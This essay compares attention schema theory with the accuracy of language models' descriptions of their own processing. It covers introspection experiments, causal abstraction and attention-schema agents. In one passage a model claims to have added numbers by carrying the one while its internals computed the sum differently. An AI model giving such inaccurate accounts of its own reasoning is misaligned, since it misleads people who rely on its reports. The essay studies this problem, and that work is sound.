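# Accuracy and usefulness in AI models' descriptions of their own processing: a comparison with the attention schema

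## The attention schema and the self-explaining language model

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues first proposed attention schema theory in 2011. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, called the attention schema, and uses it to help control attention, much as it uses a simplified model of the body to help control movement. The schema contains no information about neurons or how their signals interact, because the brain doesn't need that detail to control attention.

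Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also describe their own processing. Anyone who asks a chatbot how it added two numbers will get an answer, usually a fluent one. A self-description is any statement a model makes about its own processing, and a self-explanation is a self-description that says how or why the model produced a particular answer. Researchers have looked inside the models and found that some self-explanations are false. Others leave out nearly everything that happens in the network. The attention schema also leaves out nearly everything, but Graziano thinks a brain would control its attention worse without it. An incomplete description can therefore still be useful, and the theory offers a way of asking when it is.

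### Attention and the model of it

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) treats attention as a competition between signals. The senses deliver far more than a brain can process in depth, so signals compete, and the winners grow stronger while the rest weaken. A bright flash can win because it is intense. The brain's current goals can also affect which signals win, by boosting those relevant to the task and suppressing others. When someone attends to an apple on a cluttered table, the visual representation of the apple has beaten those of the plate and the wall, and it now has much more influence on memory, decisions and movement.

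To explain how a brain might control this contest, Graziano and Webb borrow the engineering principle that a controller works better when it has a model of the thing it controls. In their example, a brain could learn to reach with an arm by trying out muscle forces and repeating whatever succeeded, but it does better with a simplified model of how forces produce movements and a running estimate of where the arm is. Neuroscientists call this model of the body's shape and position the body schema. It contains nothing about bone structure or the chemistry of muscle contraction. It can also expand to include a hat, which is how women who wore tall feathers got through doors without breaking the feathers.

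The body schema can also be wrong, and most of the experimental evidence for it comes from its errors. After a few minutes with the left hand out of sight under a table, a person has trouble pointing to it from above. If something nudges the hand and the schema isn't updated, the next reach for a cup may overshoot and knock it over. People with a phantom limb still feel an arm they have lost because the schema still includes it.

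Graziano and Webb propose that the brain treats attention in the same way. A person looking at an apple has a model of the apple and a model of the self. The theory adds a third model, the attention schema, which represents the attention that links the two, so that the brain contains something like "I am attending to this apple" as well as "there is an apple". The schema depicts attention as a kind of mental possession that makes it possible to act on the apple or remember it. It leaves out neurons, signal competition and lateral inhibition (the suppression of one neuron's activity by its neighbours). Graziano and Webb compare the schema to colour. An apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which the visual system reduces to a much simpler property, red, that is enough for picking fruit.

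A model of attention can be used to predict behaviour as well as to steer attention. Somebody on a diet who knows how attention works can predict their own behaviour near a dessert tray, and will avoid standing beside it. The model also helps predict what other animals will do, so somebody on safari who notices that a lion is attending to them will get back in the car.

The claim about control can be tested. Graziano and Webb identify awareness of a thing with the schema's depiction of attention to it. If a person's attention goes to something of which they are unaware, the schema has failed to update, and they should control that attention less well. Graziano and Webb cite a 1997 experiment by McCormick, in which a cue on one side of a screen meant that a target would probably appear on the other side. People who noticed the cue could shift their attention from it to the likely location.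 When they were unaware of the cue, their attention stayed on it and they performed worse. The result fits the theory, but it is evidence for a schema only if awareness really is the schema's depiction of attention. Graziano (2016) also concedes in *Consciousness Engineered* that experimenters usually have to change a stimulus substantially to keep people unaware of it, which makes the aware and unaware conditions hard to compare.

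### From a thing to a sentence about it

Graziano points out that a rat could have and use an attention schema, despite having no language and little capacity for abstract thought. People, however, also talk about their attention and experience, and *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) describes how anything in the world or inside a person gets into speech. In its example, Bob reports that there is a red apple in front of him. Light from the apple (Item 1) sets off activity in Bob's visual system, which builds a model of the apple (Item 2). That model feeds a network for higher thought (Item 3), where Bob has concepts such as "apple" and "red". This network drives the speech areas that move his muscles (Item 4).

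Item 2 is automatic. Bob cannot decide to have his visual system model a banana while he is looking at an apple. Item 2 also needs a connection to Item 1, which the light-sensitive cells of the eye provide in this case, because a brain can only think and talk about what it has first encoded.

The same holds for anything Bob reports about himself, and Graziano illustrates this with blood flow. Blood moves through the brain in a complicated pattern that nobody can describe by introspection. Neurons could in principle have evolved to detect and encode this pattern, since it is physical, but as far as anyone knows they did not, or at least not in a form that reaches higher thought. A vital process can therefore run constantly inside a system without the system being able to report anything about it.

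In his 2016 paper, Graziano imagines building a robot in stages. The robot has a language interface that, like a search engine, takes in a question, searches the robot's internal models and reports what it finds. When the only model is of an apple, the interface can report the apple's colour and shape but not whether the robot is aware of it. Graziano then adds a model of the robot itself. The robot can now report its height and that it grew up in Buffalo, but still nothing about a mental relation between itself and the apple. Once it has a model of attention as well, it answers that it has "a mental possession of the apple", and that this possession has no physical properties anyone could describe. The answer sounds mystical because the model of attention doesn't include the mechanism of attention.

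Graziano also considers the possibility that Bob's model of conscious experience has no Item 1 behind it, and that Bob picked up the idea from his culture. He thinks this is unlikely in people, because evolution would hardly have produced brains that use energy to model things that do not exist, and because a similar model seems to be present in almost every human brain, whatever the culture. Neither argument rules out this possibility for a system that learned to talk about minds from human writing.

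Attention schema theory is primarily a theory of consciousness, and it is disputed. Graziano and Webb argue that a brain relying only on its attention schema would conclude that it has a non-physical awareness of things, and that this is why people are so sure they have one. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a 2026 position paper by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, favours research on the theory but sets out the standard objection that a functional account explains why people claim to have experience and leaves experience itself unexplained. It also discusses an objection from biological naturalists, who hold that a model of attention may miss the information that makes a creature conscious. Graziano denies that his theory makes consciousness an illusion. He prefers the word "caricature" because the schema depicts something real.

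In the rival global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its many specialised systems. Graziano objects that broadcasting information about an apple gives Bob no information about his experience of the apple, though he thinks the two theories converge if the brain also models its own workspace. The commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) starts from the workspace theory but partly agrees with Graziano, linking the brain's ability to report on itself to having a schematic model of its own attention.

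The theory's claim about function does not depend on its claim about experience. A simplified model of attention may help a brain control its attention better whether or not that model explains experience, and an experiment could refute the claim about function without addressing why experience exists. A comparison with language models requires only the claim about function.

### What happens inside a language model

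A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of processing stages, or layers, and each layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes this vector as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. By the last layer, it contains a prediction of the next token, which a fixed matrix converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system uses these scores to choose a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Most of today's models are what *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "decoder-only", meaning that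 a single stack predicts each token from those before it.

The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change from one input to the next. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the network is in use.

"Attention" has a technical meaning in this design, the transformer. It is the operation that moves information from one position to another. Each position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and each position j produces a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The weight that position i puts on position j is

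aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions m up to and including i. Position i then receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In the sentence "The cat sat down because it was tired", the position of "it" might put a large weight on "cat" and so take in information about what "it" refers to. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others, which is at least reminiscent of signals competing in the brain. But a transformer computes many such sets of weights side by side in every layer, at every position. No single item wins the model's attention in the way that the apple wins Bob's.

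A transformer uses attention extensively, but this doesn't mean it has a model of its attention. The attention weights steer information, but the residual stream receives the weighted mixture of values, not the weights themselves. Later layers could perhaps recover something about the weights from this mixture, and training might have taught them to, but the design doesn't require it. In this respect, the weights resemble the brain's blood flow. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes a transformer with a model of attention deliberately built in, using an architecture based on Graziano's theory.

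In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of human text, much of which describes what people are thinking and how they worked something out. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) warns that this text teaches a model to act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by reinforcing answers they approve of, including answers about the model itself. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned to say so in training, not because it inspected anything. Bob's chain runs from a thing, through an automatic model of it, to thought and speech, whereas training lets a language model learn what to say about itself directly from other people's sentences.

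Researchers can find out which internal parts an ability relies on through ablation, which means removing or disabling a component and seeing what fails. Anthropic's researchers did this with the J-space, a set of internal representations that the model is poised to put into words. They identified these representations with the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the researchers deleted the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. Neurologists draw similar inferences from injuries. Damage to the superior parietal lobule, a region that seems essential for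 computing the body schema, can leave people with trouble controlling their movements. In both cases, the loss shows that an ability depends on a component, but it doesn't prove that the component is a model of anything.

In a podcast interview, PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, Graziano grants that current language models have some of the pieces of a self-model, particularly conceptual representations, but doubts that they have the stable, automatic self-models he finds in people. In terms of his chain, they would have Item 3 and Item 4 without a proper Item 2. Anthropic's J-space results complicate this a little. When Claude plays a character, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" become active in its J-space at the start of each turn, though nobody has asked about the role-play. That looks like some automatic tracking of what the model is doing, but it is not a model of attention and may be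 too patchy to count as stable.

### Behaviour, state and method

The evidence that could count against a self-description depends on what it describes. "I prefer short answers" is about behaviour, so anyone with a sample of the model's answers can check it by counting words. Models can describe their behaviour correctly without specific training in self-report. Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular habits but not to describe them, and the models could still do so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) starts from this finding.

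The statement "I am thinking about bread" describes a present state, and the visible text alone cannot show whether it is true. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a Claude model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. He then repeated the test with concept injection, adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing at a point before the inserted word, and the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both tests, so the difference in the answers came from the activations. But a report can be true without being introspective. Suppose an experimenter steers a model toward the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then complete the sentence with the word it was already likely to produce. Lindsey would not call that introspection,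 because nothing in the model registered the state before the sentence was finished.

A model that says "I carried the one" is describing its method, and the description is true only if it took those steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how a model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to work out for itself how to do arithmetic.

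The single sentence "I kept my answer short because you seemed to be in a hurry" makes all three sorts of claim. It describes behaviour, attributes to the model a judgement about the user, and asserts that the judgement caused the brevity. The first two claims could be true and the third false, if the brevity came from a habit that post-training instilled.

Whether such statements resemble the attention schema depends on what they are useful for and what they are accurate about. In Graziano's theory, the schema improves the brain's performance by helping it control attention, and that control suffers when the schema fails. A language model's self-description might likewise improve the model's performance, might only help a reader predict the model better than they otherwise could, or might do neither. The schema tracks what attention is doing and what follows from it but leaves out the mechanism,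 whereas "I carried the one" is a claim about mechanism and has to be judged as one. How much a self-description may leave out depends on whether it is meant to improve the model's performance or help a reader predict the model.

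## Deciding what a self-description is about and what it may leave out

Before checking a self-description, we have to decide what it is about, how much detail it should give and what would make it false. Suppose a language model suggests a diagnosis of acid reflux and, when the doctor asks why, answers that the symptoms point that way. Belinda Li uses a similar case in *Introspective Interpretability* and counts the way a model's outputs change with its inputs as part of its behaviour. The model's answer could therefore describe either its behaviour or the internal process that led from the symptoms to the diagnosis. If it means that different symptoms would have led to a different diagnosis, the doctor can test it by changing the symptoms given to the model. Checking a claim about the internal process requires looking inside the network.

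The same process can also be described in more or less detail. Li imagines a model telling an expert which neuron in which layer contributed to an output, and giving everyone else a summary. She thinks the neuron-level version would be useless to most people, and that more abstract explanations may be less faithful to what the model did. But a summary doesn't have to be less true. If a bill came to £1,204, saying that it came to more than £1,000 is vaguer but still correct.

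A reader can mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Li's diagnostic model may tend to agree with whatever the user suggests, even against the clinical evidence. If the user had suggested reflux, the answer "I considered the symptoms" could be true but incomplete. Somebody who asks for a reason usually wants to know what made the difference, so many people would take this answer to mean "I considered only the symptoms", which would be false. The doctor therefore needs to know whether the answer is meant to list everything that mattered.

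### Omission and distortion

Philosophers of science distinguish abstraction, which leaves out some of a thing's properties, from idealization, which gives it properties it doesn't have. An astronomer calculating a planet's orbit leaves out the planet's colour, which is abstraction, and treats the planet as a single point, which is idealization. For self-descriptions, the corresponding terms are omission, which leaves out detail without saying anything false, and distortion, which describes something falsely.

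It isn't always obvious whether a description has left something out or distorted it. If an equation for a block sliding across a floor has no term for friction, it predicts that the block will never stop, so the omission amounts to a false claim that there is no friction. A calculation of a planet's orbit can leave out the planet's colour, because repainting the planet would not change its orbit. One way to tell a harmless omission from a hidden distortion is to vary the missing thing and see whether the description's predictions go wrong.

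A distortion can also be harmless for some purposes. We can calculate the Earth's orbit accurately by treating the Earth as a point, but we can't predict tides that way, because they depend on the Moon pulling harder on one side of the Earth than on the other.

### Is the attention schema incomplete or false?

The attention schema omits a great deal, including the mechanism of attention. Graziano and Webb write that, without the mechanism, it "would appear to depict a physically impossible entity", a process that does everything attention does with nothing to make it happen. The omission alone wouldn't create that impression. A bus timetable omits engines, but passengers don't conclude that buses run without them, because they know about engines from elsewhere. In Graziano and Webb's account, the schema is the only relevant information the brain has, so the brain can't correct the impression.

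The philosopher François Kammerer asked why an attention schema that leaves out physical substance should convince people so strongly that consciousness has none. They could instead think that consciousness has a weight and size they don't yet know. Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, answers with a comparison. When someone taps you on the shoulder, your brain builds a model of the touch that includes its location, pressure and duration. The model contains no information about taste, not even that taste is absent. Yet you don't suppose that the tap has a flavour you haven't identified, because taste is irrelevant to it. Graziano thinks physical attributes are likewise irrelevant to awareness as the schema represents it.

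A person who concludes that a tap has no taste is right, but one who concludes that attention has no physical substance is wrong, since attention consists of neurons interacting. The model of a tap leaves out taste just as the model of attention leaves out physical substance, so the omission can't be what makes the second conclusion false. The mistake is to infer that a thing lacks a property because the model of it leaves that property out.

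The comparison doesn't fully explain why people decide that awareness in particular is ethereal. Most people can recall a phone number without any idea of how their brain retrieved it, yet few conclude that memory for phone numbers is ethereal. The schema also doesn't leave out every physical property. Graziano holds that it gives attention a rough location inside the person, which is about right, whereas a tap has no position on any scale of taste.

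Graziano's account of how one might design an attention schema suggests that the schema adds or replaces content as well as omitting it. He imagines starting with a textbook description of attention and removing the neurons, the brain areas and the technical distinctions. He says this leaves an amorphous "thing" inside a person, a mental stuff that can grasp objects. But deleting sentences from a true description leaves only true sentences. The shortened description might still state that the brain processes some information more deeply than the rest, and that this information has more effect on memory and action. It wouldn't mention mental stuff or grasping, so the designer would have to add those ideas or substitute them for part of the original.

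In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) calls awareness a caricature, meaning that it simplifies and distorts a real object but has some use. He adds that information is lost at every step between a thing and speech about it. An error in what a person says could therefore have entered during modelling, thinking or speaking.

In his 2024 paper, Graziano compares the representation of consciousness to a photograph of a house that someone has photocopied too many times. The picture omits the bricks and distorts the house's sharp edges into smudges. A viewer who believed the house was flat and three inches tall would be making a further mistake, about what kind of thing the picture is. Belief in a non-physical awareness might be this last kind of error, in which case the schema itself could be perfectly good.

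In some of Graziano's other work, however, the brain's model of a mind includes content that is plainly false. Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, propose that people automatically model a mind as a fluid substance that can flow out of the body towards whatever it attends to, and as a kind of energy that can push on things. They cite experiments in which people deny believing that beams come out of the eyes but behave as if they believed something like this. Nothing flows out of the eyes, so the model is distorted. They still think it is useful, much as a city map is useful although the city is neither flat nor made of coloured lines.

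These claims also differ in what would make them false. Benjamin Franklin tested Mesmer's supposed magnetic force between people, later experimenters tested whether a stare has any power, and neither found an effect. Graziano and colleagues say no such experiment is possible for the third part of the model, a subjective experience that takes hold of information, because it implies no particular effect on an outside object. They still put it in the same category as the beams because it resembles them, which is weaker evidence than an experiment like Franklin's. The beam experiments concern how people model someone else's gaze. They don't show that a brain uses a model of a beam to control its own attention, although Graziano and colleagues propose that one model serves both purposes.

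Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, treats the schema as false as well as incomplete, because it represents a simple relation of awareness where there is really a set of complicated processes. He argues that even this doesn't explain how strongly people resist the idea that consciousness is an illusion. Graziano had compared the resistance to the reception of Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture, which seemed implausible because the visual system represents white as simple. Kammerer replies that he is very confident he has two hands, but can easily imagine being wrong, for instance because he is dreaming. When he tries to imagine that he only seems to be experiencing a friend's red dress, he can't make clear sense of the idea. If he is right, neither an omission nor an ordinary false belief is enough to explain why people are so convinced that consciousness is real.

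Part of the dispute is over the word "illusion". Blackmore, in *But AST really is illusionism*, argues that an illusion is something that isn't what it seems, so the theory is illusionist. Graziano answers that nobody calls an ordinary arm an illusion merely because the brain's model of it lacks muscle attachments. He does count a phantom limb as an illusion, because the model no longer matches the body. By 2024 he was describing his theory as overtly illusionist, though he still preferred "caricature". Calling the schema an illusion or a caricature doesn't settle whether a particular part of it leaves something out or gets it wrong.

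The philosophers Krzysztof Dołęga and Joe Dewhurst criticise the theory from another direction. They think it lacks a plausible computational account of how a brain would come to have such a sparse schema, and they take one from predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, reports their argument that the sparseness is a requirement of any such model, because the brain has to balance complexity against accuracy. In this framework the brain minimises a quantity called free energy:

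F = complexity − accuracy.

Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match what the brain observes, and complexity is roughly the amount of information the model uses to make them. If adding neurons to the schema raised its complexity by 3 units and its accuracy by 1, F (complexity minus accuracy) would rise by 2, so the brain would do better without the extra neurons.

This explains what causes the omission, which Graziano leaves rather vague when he appeals to what the brain "needs". But the formula would also favour a short false model over a long true one that predicted equally well, so it could justify adding a false detail, such as a beam, as easily as leaving out a true one. It also doesn't explain why someone would go from "there are no neurons in my model of attention" to "there are no neurons in attention". The touch comparison is still Graziano's best explanation of that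 step.

### When a coarse description is accurate

A description that omits most of a process can still be right about the process at its own level. Causal abstraction, a theory from the study of causal models, makes this precise. It compares a detailed system with a simpler one that is supposed to describe it. A map, τ, turns each detailed state into a coarse one, as a weather report turns millions of moving molecules into "windy". An intervention is a deliberate change to the system, and each detailed intervention i has a coarse counterpart, i′. The coarse description is accurate if, for every intervention in an agreed set,

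τ(the detailed system after i) = the coarse system after i′.

Intervening on the detailed system and then coarsening the result has to give the same answer as coarsening first and then intervening on the simple version. A description that just happened to fit the system's present state would fail once someone changed the system.

Suppose one position in a transformer's text draws information from three items, A, B and C, with attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so A gets a weight of 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 0.67, while B gets 0.24 and C gets 0.09. Someone might describe the position's attention as "mostly on A".

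The description leaves out the exponentials and all three numbers. To test it, change the scores and calculate the weights again.

| Scores for A, B, C | Weights for A, B, C | Largest weight | Is it more than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | A | Yes |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | B | Yes |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | A | Yes |
| 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | A | No |

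Suppose the coarse rule is that the item with the highest score gets the largest weight. Raising B's score to 3 makes it the highest, so the rule predicts that the largest weight moves from A to B. The detailed calculation confirms this, giving B a weight of about 0.71, so the description "mostly on A" would now be wrong. The rule holds for any scores without a tie, because a higher score always produces a larger exponential and all three weights share the same divisor. It is therefore exactly accurate about which item gets the largest weight, though it leaves out almost all of the arithmetic.

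Raising B's score only to 1.5 lowers A's weight from 0.67 to 0.57 and raises B's from 0.24 to 0.35, but the description "mostly on A" stays the same. Later stages of the network receive a different mixture of information from A and B, so their output could change even though the description hasn't. The description is still enough for someone who only wants to know which item has the most weight, but someone who wants to know how close B is to overtaking A needs a finer one, such as "mostly on A, with B some way behind".

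The last row shows why we have to settle what the words mean first. A has the largest weight there, but only 0.37 of the total, so the highest-scoring item doesn't always get more than half the weight. The description is true if "mostly" means "more than on any other item", but false if it means "more than half". We can't tell from the calculation which meaning the speaker intended.

The original weights could be described as "on A", "on B" or "a beam reaches A". "On A" correctly identifies the item with the most weight, but it omits B and C, which together have a third of the weight. "On B" is false if it is meant to name the item with the most weight, even though it makes no claim about mechanism. "A beam reaches A" names the right item but gives a false account of how the information gets there.

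If the speaker updates the beam whenever the scores change, switching to "a beam reaches B" when B's score rises to 3, the beam will always reach the leading item. Somebody who used the description only to find that item would do as well as with "on A". The falsehood begins to matter when they expect the beam to behave like one. They might think that something could block it, or that it would take longer to reach a more distant item, and nothing in the softmax calculation supports either expectation. The eye beams in Graziano's account of social life would be useful and false in the same way. They could help a person keep track of what somebody else is looking at, but would mislead anyone who tried to feel the pressure of a stare.

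### Testing the match in a real network

Every quantity in the softmax example is visible, but in a trained network researchers first have to find which activations correspond to a step in the simpler description. The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and his colleagues developed a test for this, the interchange intervention, which replaces some of the network's activations for one input with the corresponding activations for another.

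Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then adds the third. Given 2, 3 and 4 it answers 9, and given 6, 1 and 5 it answers 12. The researcher finds the activations that seem to hold the first subtotal and copies them from the second run into the first. If the description is right, the network should now add the subtotal 7 from the second run to the 4 from the first and answer 11. The network would be unlikely to answer 11 by accident, because neither input normally produces it.

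Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the simpler description predicts:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted answer ÷ all swaps tested.

A score of 1 means that the description was right about every swap. A high score is weaker evidence for the description if the network can answer only "yes" or "no", because a wrong description will then often match the network's answers by luck. The strength of the evidence also depends on which inputs the researcher chose, since a description could score 0.95 and still fail on the kind of input that matters most.

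Recent critics object to something more basic, the freedom to choose the map between activations and the steps of the description. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also obtained perfect interchange intervention accuracy from language models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task. A complicated enough map can compute the answer itself and then find a change to the activations that makes the network produce it, in which case the high score reflects the map's computation rather than the network's.

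Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't do much computing of their own. But a correct description could then get a low score if the network doesn't store the relevant quantities in a simple form. Running the same test on an untrained network also helps, because if that network scores just as well, the result is no evidence about what training produced.

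People have the same freedom when they interpret a model's words. If a model says that it added the first two numbers before the third, the swap can test that claim if "added first" refers to a definite order of internal steps. A sympathetic reader who decides afterwards what the model meant can make almost any answer true, including Claude's statement that it carried the one when adding. The reader therefore has to choose the interpretation before seeing the result of the swap, and count the description as wrong if the network then answers 9.

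## Testing usefulness by removing the self-model

A self-model can be accurate without being useful to the system that contains it. A car's fuel gauge, for example, may be exact, but it doesn't help if the driver never looks at it. To test whether a self-model improves a system's performance, researchers train the system with the self-model, then remove it and see what fails. They also train a second system without a self-model, because the first may have come to rely on its self-model even if it could have learned to perform just as well without one.

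The engineering principle behind Graziano's theory is that a controller works better with a model of what it controls. The best-known argument for this principle is a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (1970). They wrote that they had shown model-making to be necessary rather than optional, and concluded that the brain must model its environment. But they proved much less than that every controller must have a model, so we can't infer from the theorem alone that a brain controlling its attention has a model of attention.

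### What the good regulator theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state s, a regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible. The measure of variation is entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. It doesn't matter whether the outcome is a good one, so a heating system that held a bedroom at 5°C all year would count as a perfect regulator.

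Suppose that in state s the best possible regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in the right direction, would make the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal, which lowers the entropy. But no regulator can have lower entropy than the best one, so all the actions it takes in state s must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore settle on a single action for each state without losing anything, which makes its action a function of the state:

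r = h(s).

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

In a room with two identical heaters and a fan, either heater can bring the temperature to 20°C in cold weather, and the fan can do so in hot weather. A regulator is a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense if it always uses the left heater when it is cold and the fan when it is hot. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the heaters keeps the room just as steady, but its action is not a function of the weather, so it is not a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is therefore wrong even by their own definition.

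The theorem's definition of a model is also very weak. Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that only copies the system's state to its output counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly. For attention, this assumption removes the problem that an attention schema is supposed to solve, because a controller that could always observe where attention was would not need a model to keep track of it.

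Wentworth proves a different theorem, giving conditions under which the best regulator must contain a model. Information has to arrive in stages, there has to be a reason to store as little of it as possible, and the later information has to determine which of many problems the regulator faces. For example, a driver who knows the destination can get by with remembering the next turn, but one who will be told the destination later needs to remember where the car is. Under these conditions, the least a regulator can store without doing worse is a set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the information received so far.

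Virgo and colleagues instead prove a result that covers every good regulator, which they define as an agent that, from a suitable starting point, keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable range indefinitely. An outside observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. For example, an agent with only one internal state can have only one belief, which never changes. This is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a brain has a representation of its attention whose removal would impair the brain's functioning.

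### An exact copy of the spotlight

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested the principle by training a small neural network to play catch. The network received a 10 by 10 grid of pixels. A ball, shown as a single black pixel, appeared somewhere in the top row and moved down over ten timesteps, first diagonally and then straight down to a random place in the bottom row. In every row except the bottom one, each of the other pixels had an even chance of being black at each timestep, so the ball was very hard to pick out. Within those rows, the noise disappeared only inside a 3 by 3 spotlight. The spotlight started on the ball, and the agent then had to move it one step at a time. The agent also moved a paddle along the bottom row to catch the ball.

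A second 10 by 10 grid served as the attention schema. It was blank except for a 3 by 3 square showing where the spotlight was. It contained no information about the ball or about the spotlight's effect on the noise. The agent had to learn from its rewards that keeping the spotlight on the ball was worthwhile and that the spotlight made the ball easier to see.

Each agent trained on 150,000 games, pausing after every hundred to play test games that it did not learn from. It had three layers of 200 units and a memory of everything it had seen in the current game. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents from different random starting points and found little variation between them.

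An agent gained half a point for every timestep with the ball in the spotlight and lost half a point for every timestep without it, so a perfect tracking score over 10 timesteps was 5. Agents with the schema scored about 3.5, which means they kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 timesteps. They also gained 2 points for a catch and lost 2 for a miss, and their average of about 0.8 means they caught about seven balls in ten.

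Wilterson and Graziano then blanked the schema in agents that had trained with it, and both scores fell sharply. This shows that these agents depended on the schema, but not that an agent needs one to do the task. The second grid had always contained a square during training, so the agents might have behaved erratically just because an empty grid was unfamiliar. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's deletion of J-space contents from Claude, since Claude had learned to work with those contents in place.

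Agents trained from the beginning with a blank schema didn't have this problem, because they had only ever received an empty grid. Their tracking score reached only about 0.4. The spotlight was on the ball for about 5.4 of the 10 timesteps, including the first, when the game put it there automatically.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that these agents did have information about where the spotlight was, since it appears in the picture as a clean patch in a noisy field, so a lack of information can't explain their failure. But this clue is not fully reliable. At most one of the nine pixels inside the spotlight is black, and nine noisy pixels will meet that description by chance 10 times in 512, or about 2% of the time. Because the spotlight could be in any of 64 places, a single frame will often contain another patch that looks just as clean. An agent could rule out false patches by comparing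 successive frames, which these agents had in memory, but it would have to learn how, which the schema made unnecessary.

The result is therefore about how hard the task is to learn. Wilterson and Graziano accept that an agent might learn it without the schema, given much more training or a larger network. They claim only that the schema makes attention drastically easier to control.

The schema in this study left out almost everything about the game except the spotlight's position, so the study does show that a self-model can be useful despite large omissions. But the schema copied that position exactly, whereas Graziano describes the brain's schema as a caricature. The study doesn't show that an imprecise schema would have worked, or that an agent would develop a schema if nobody supplied one.

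### A schema the agent made for itself

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, studied both questions with a modified version of the game. The second grid still contained a 3 by 3 square that started in the same place as the spotlight, but the square no longer followed the spotlight. The agent moved it with a separate set of actions and got no reward for putting it in any particular place. The spotlight and the square each moved down one row per timestep, and the agent chose whether each went straight or diagonally left or right. Piefke and colleagues also used a newer training method and removed the memory of earlier frames.

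The agent learned to use the square. The table compares its average scores with those of the other agents and altered versions when half the pixels were noisy, as in the original game. A perfect score was now 4 for tracking and 2 for catching.

| Agent | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Has an exact copy of the spotlight's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Moves the square itself, but its movements are random in testing | 0.93 | −0.03 |
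| Moves the square itself, but the square is missing in testing | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

Piefke and colleagues consider moving the square randomly a fairer test than removing it, because the agent still receives the kind of input it trained on. The scores support this view, since removing the square lowered the agent's score much more than scrambling its movements did, so part of the damage probably came from the unfamiliar blank grid. Even so, scrambling cut the tracking score from 3.74 to 0.93, or from about 7.7 timesteps out of 8 to about 4.9, which shows that what the agent had learned to do with the square clearly mattered.

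To find out what information the square carried, Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to work out the spotlight's position from the square alone. These networks were right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing among 64 positions. But they were still right 40% of the time when the square moved at random, so the agent's own choices added only about 21 percentage points. The networks did well even with random movement because the square was always in the same row as the spotlight and started in the same column.

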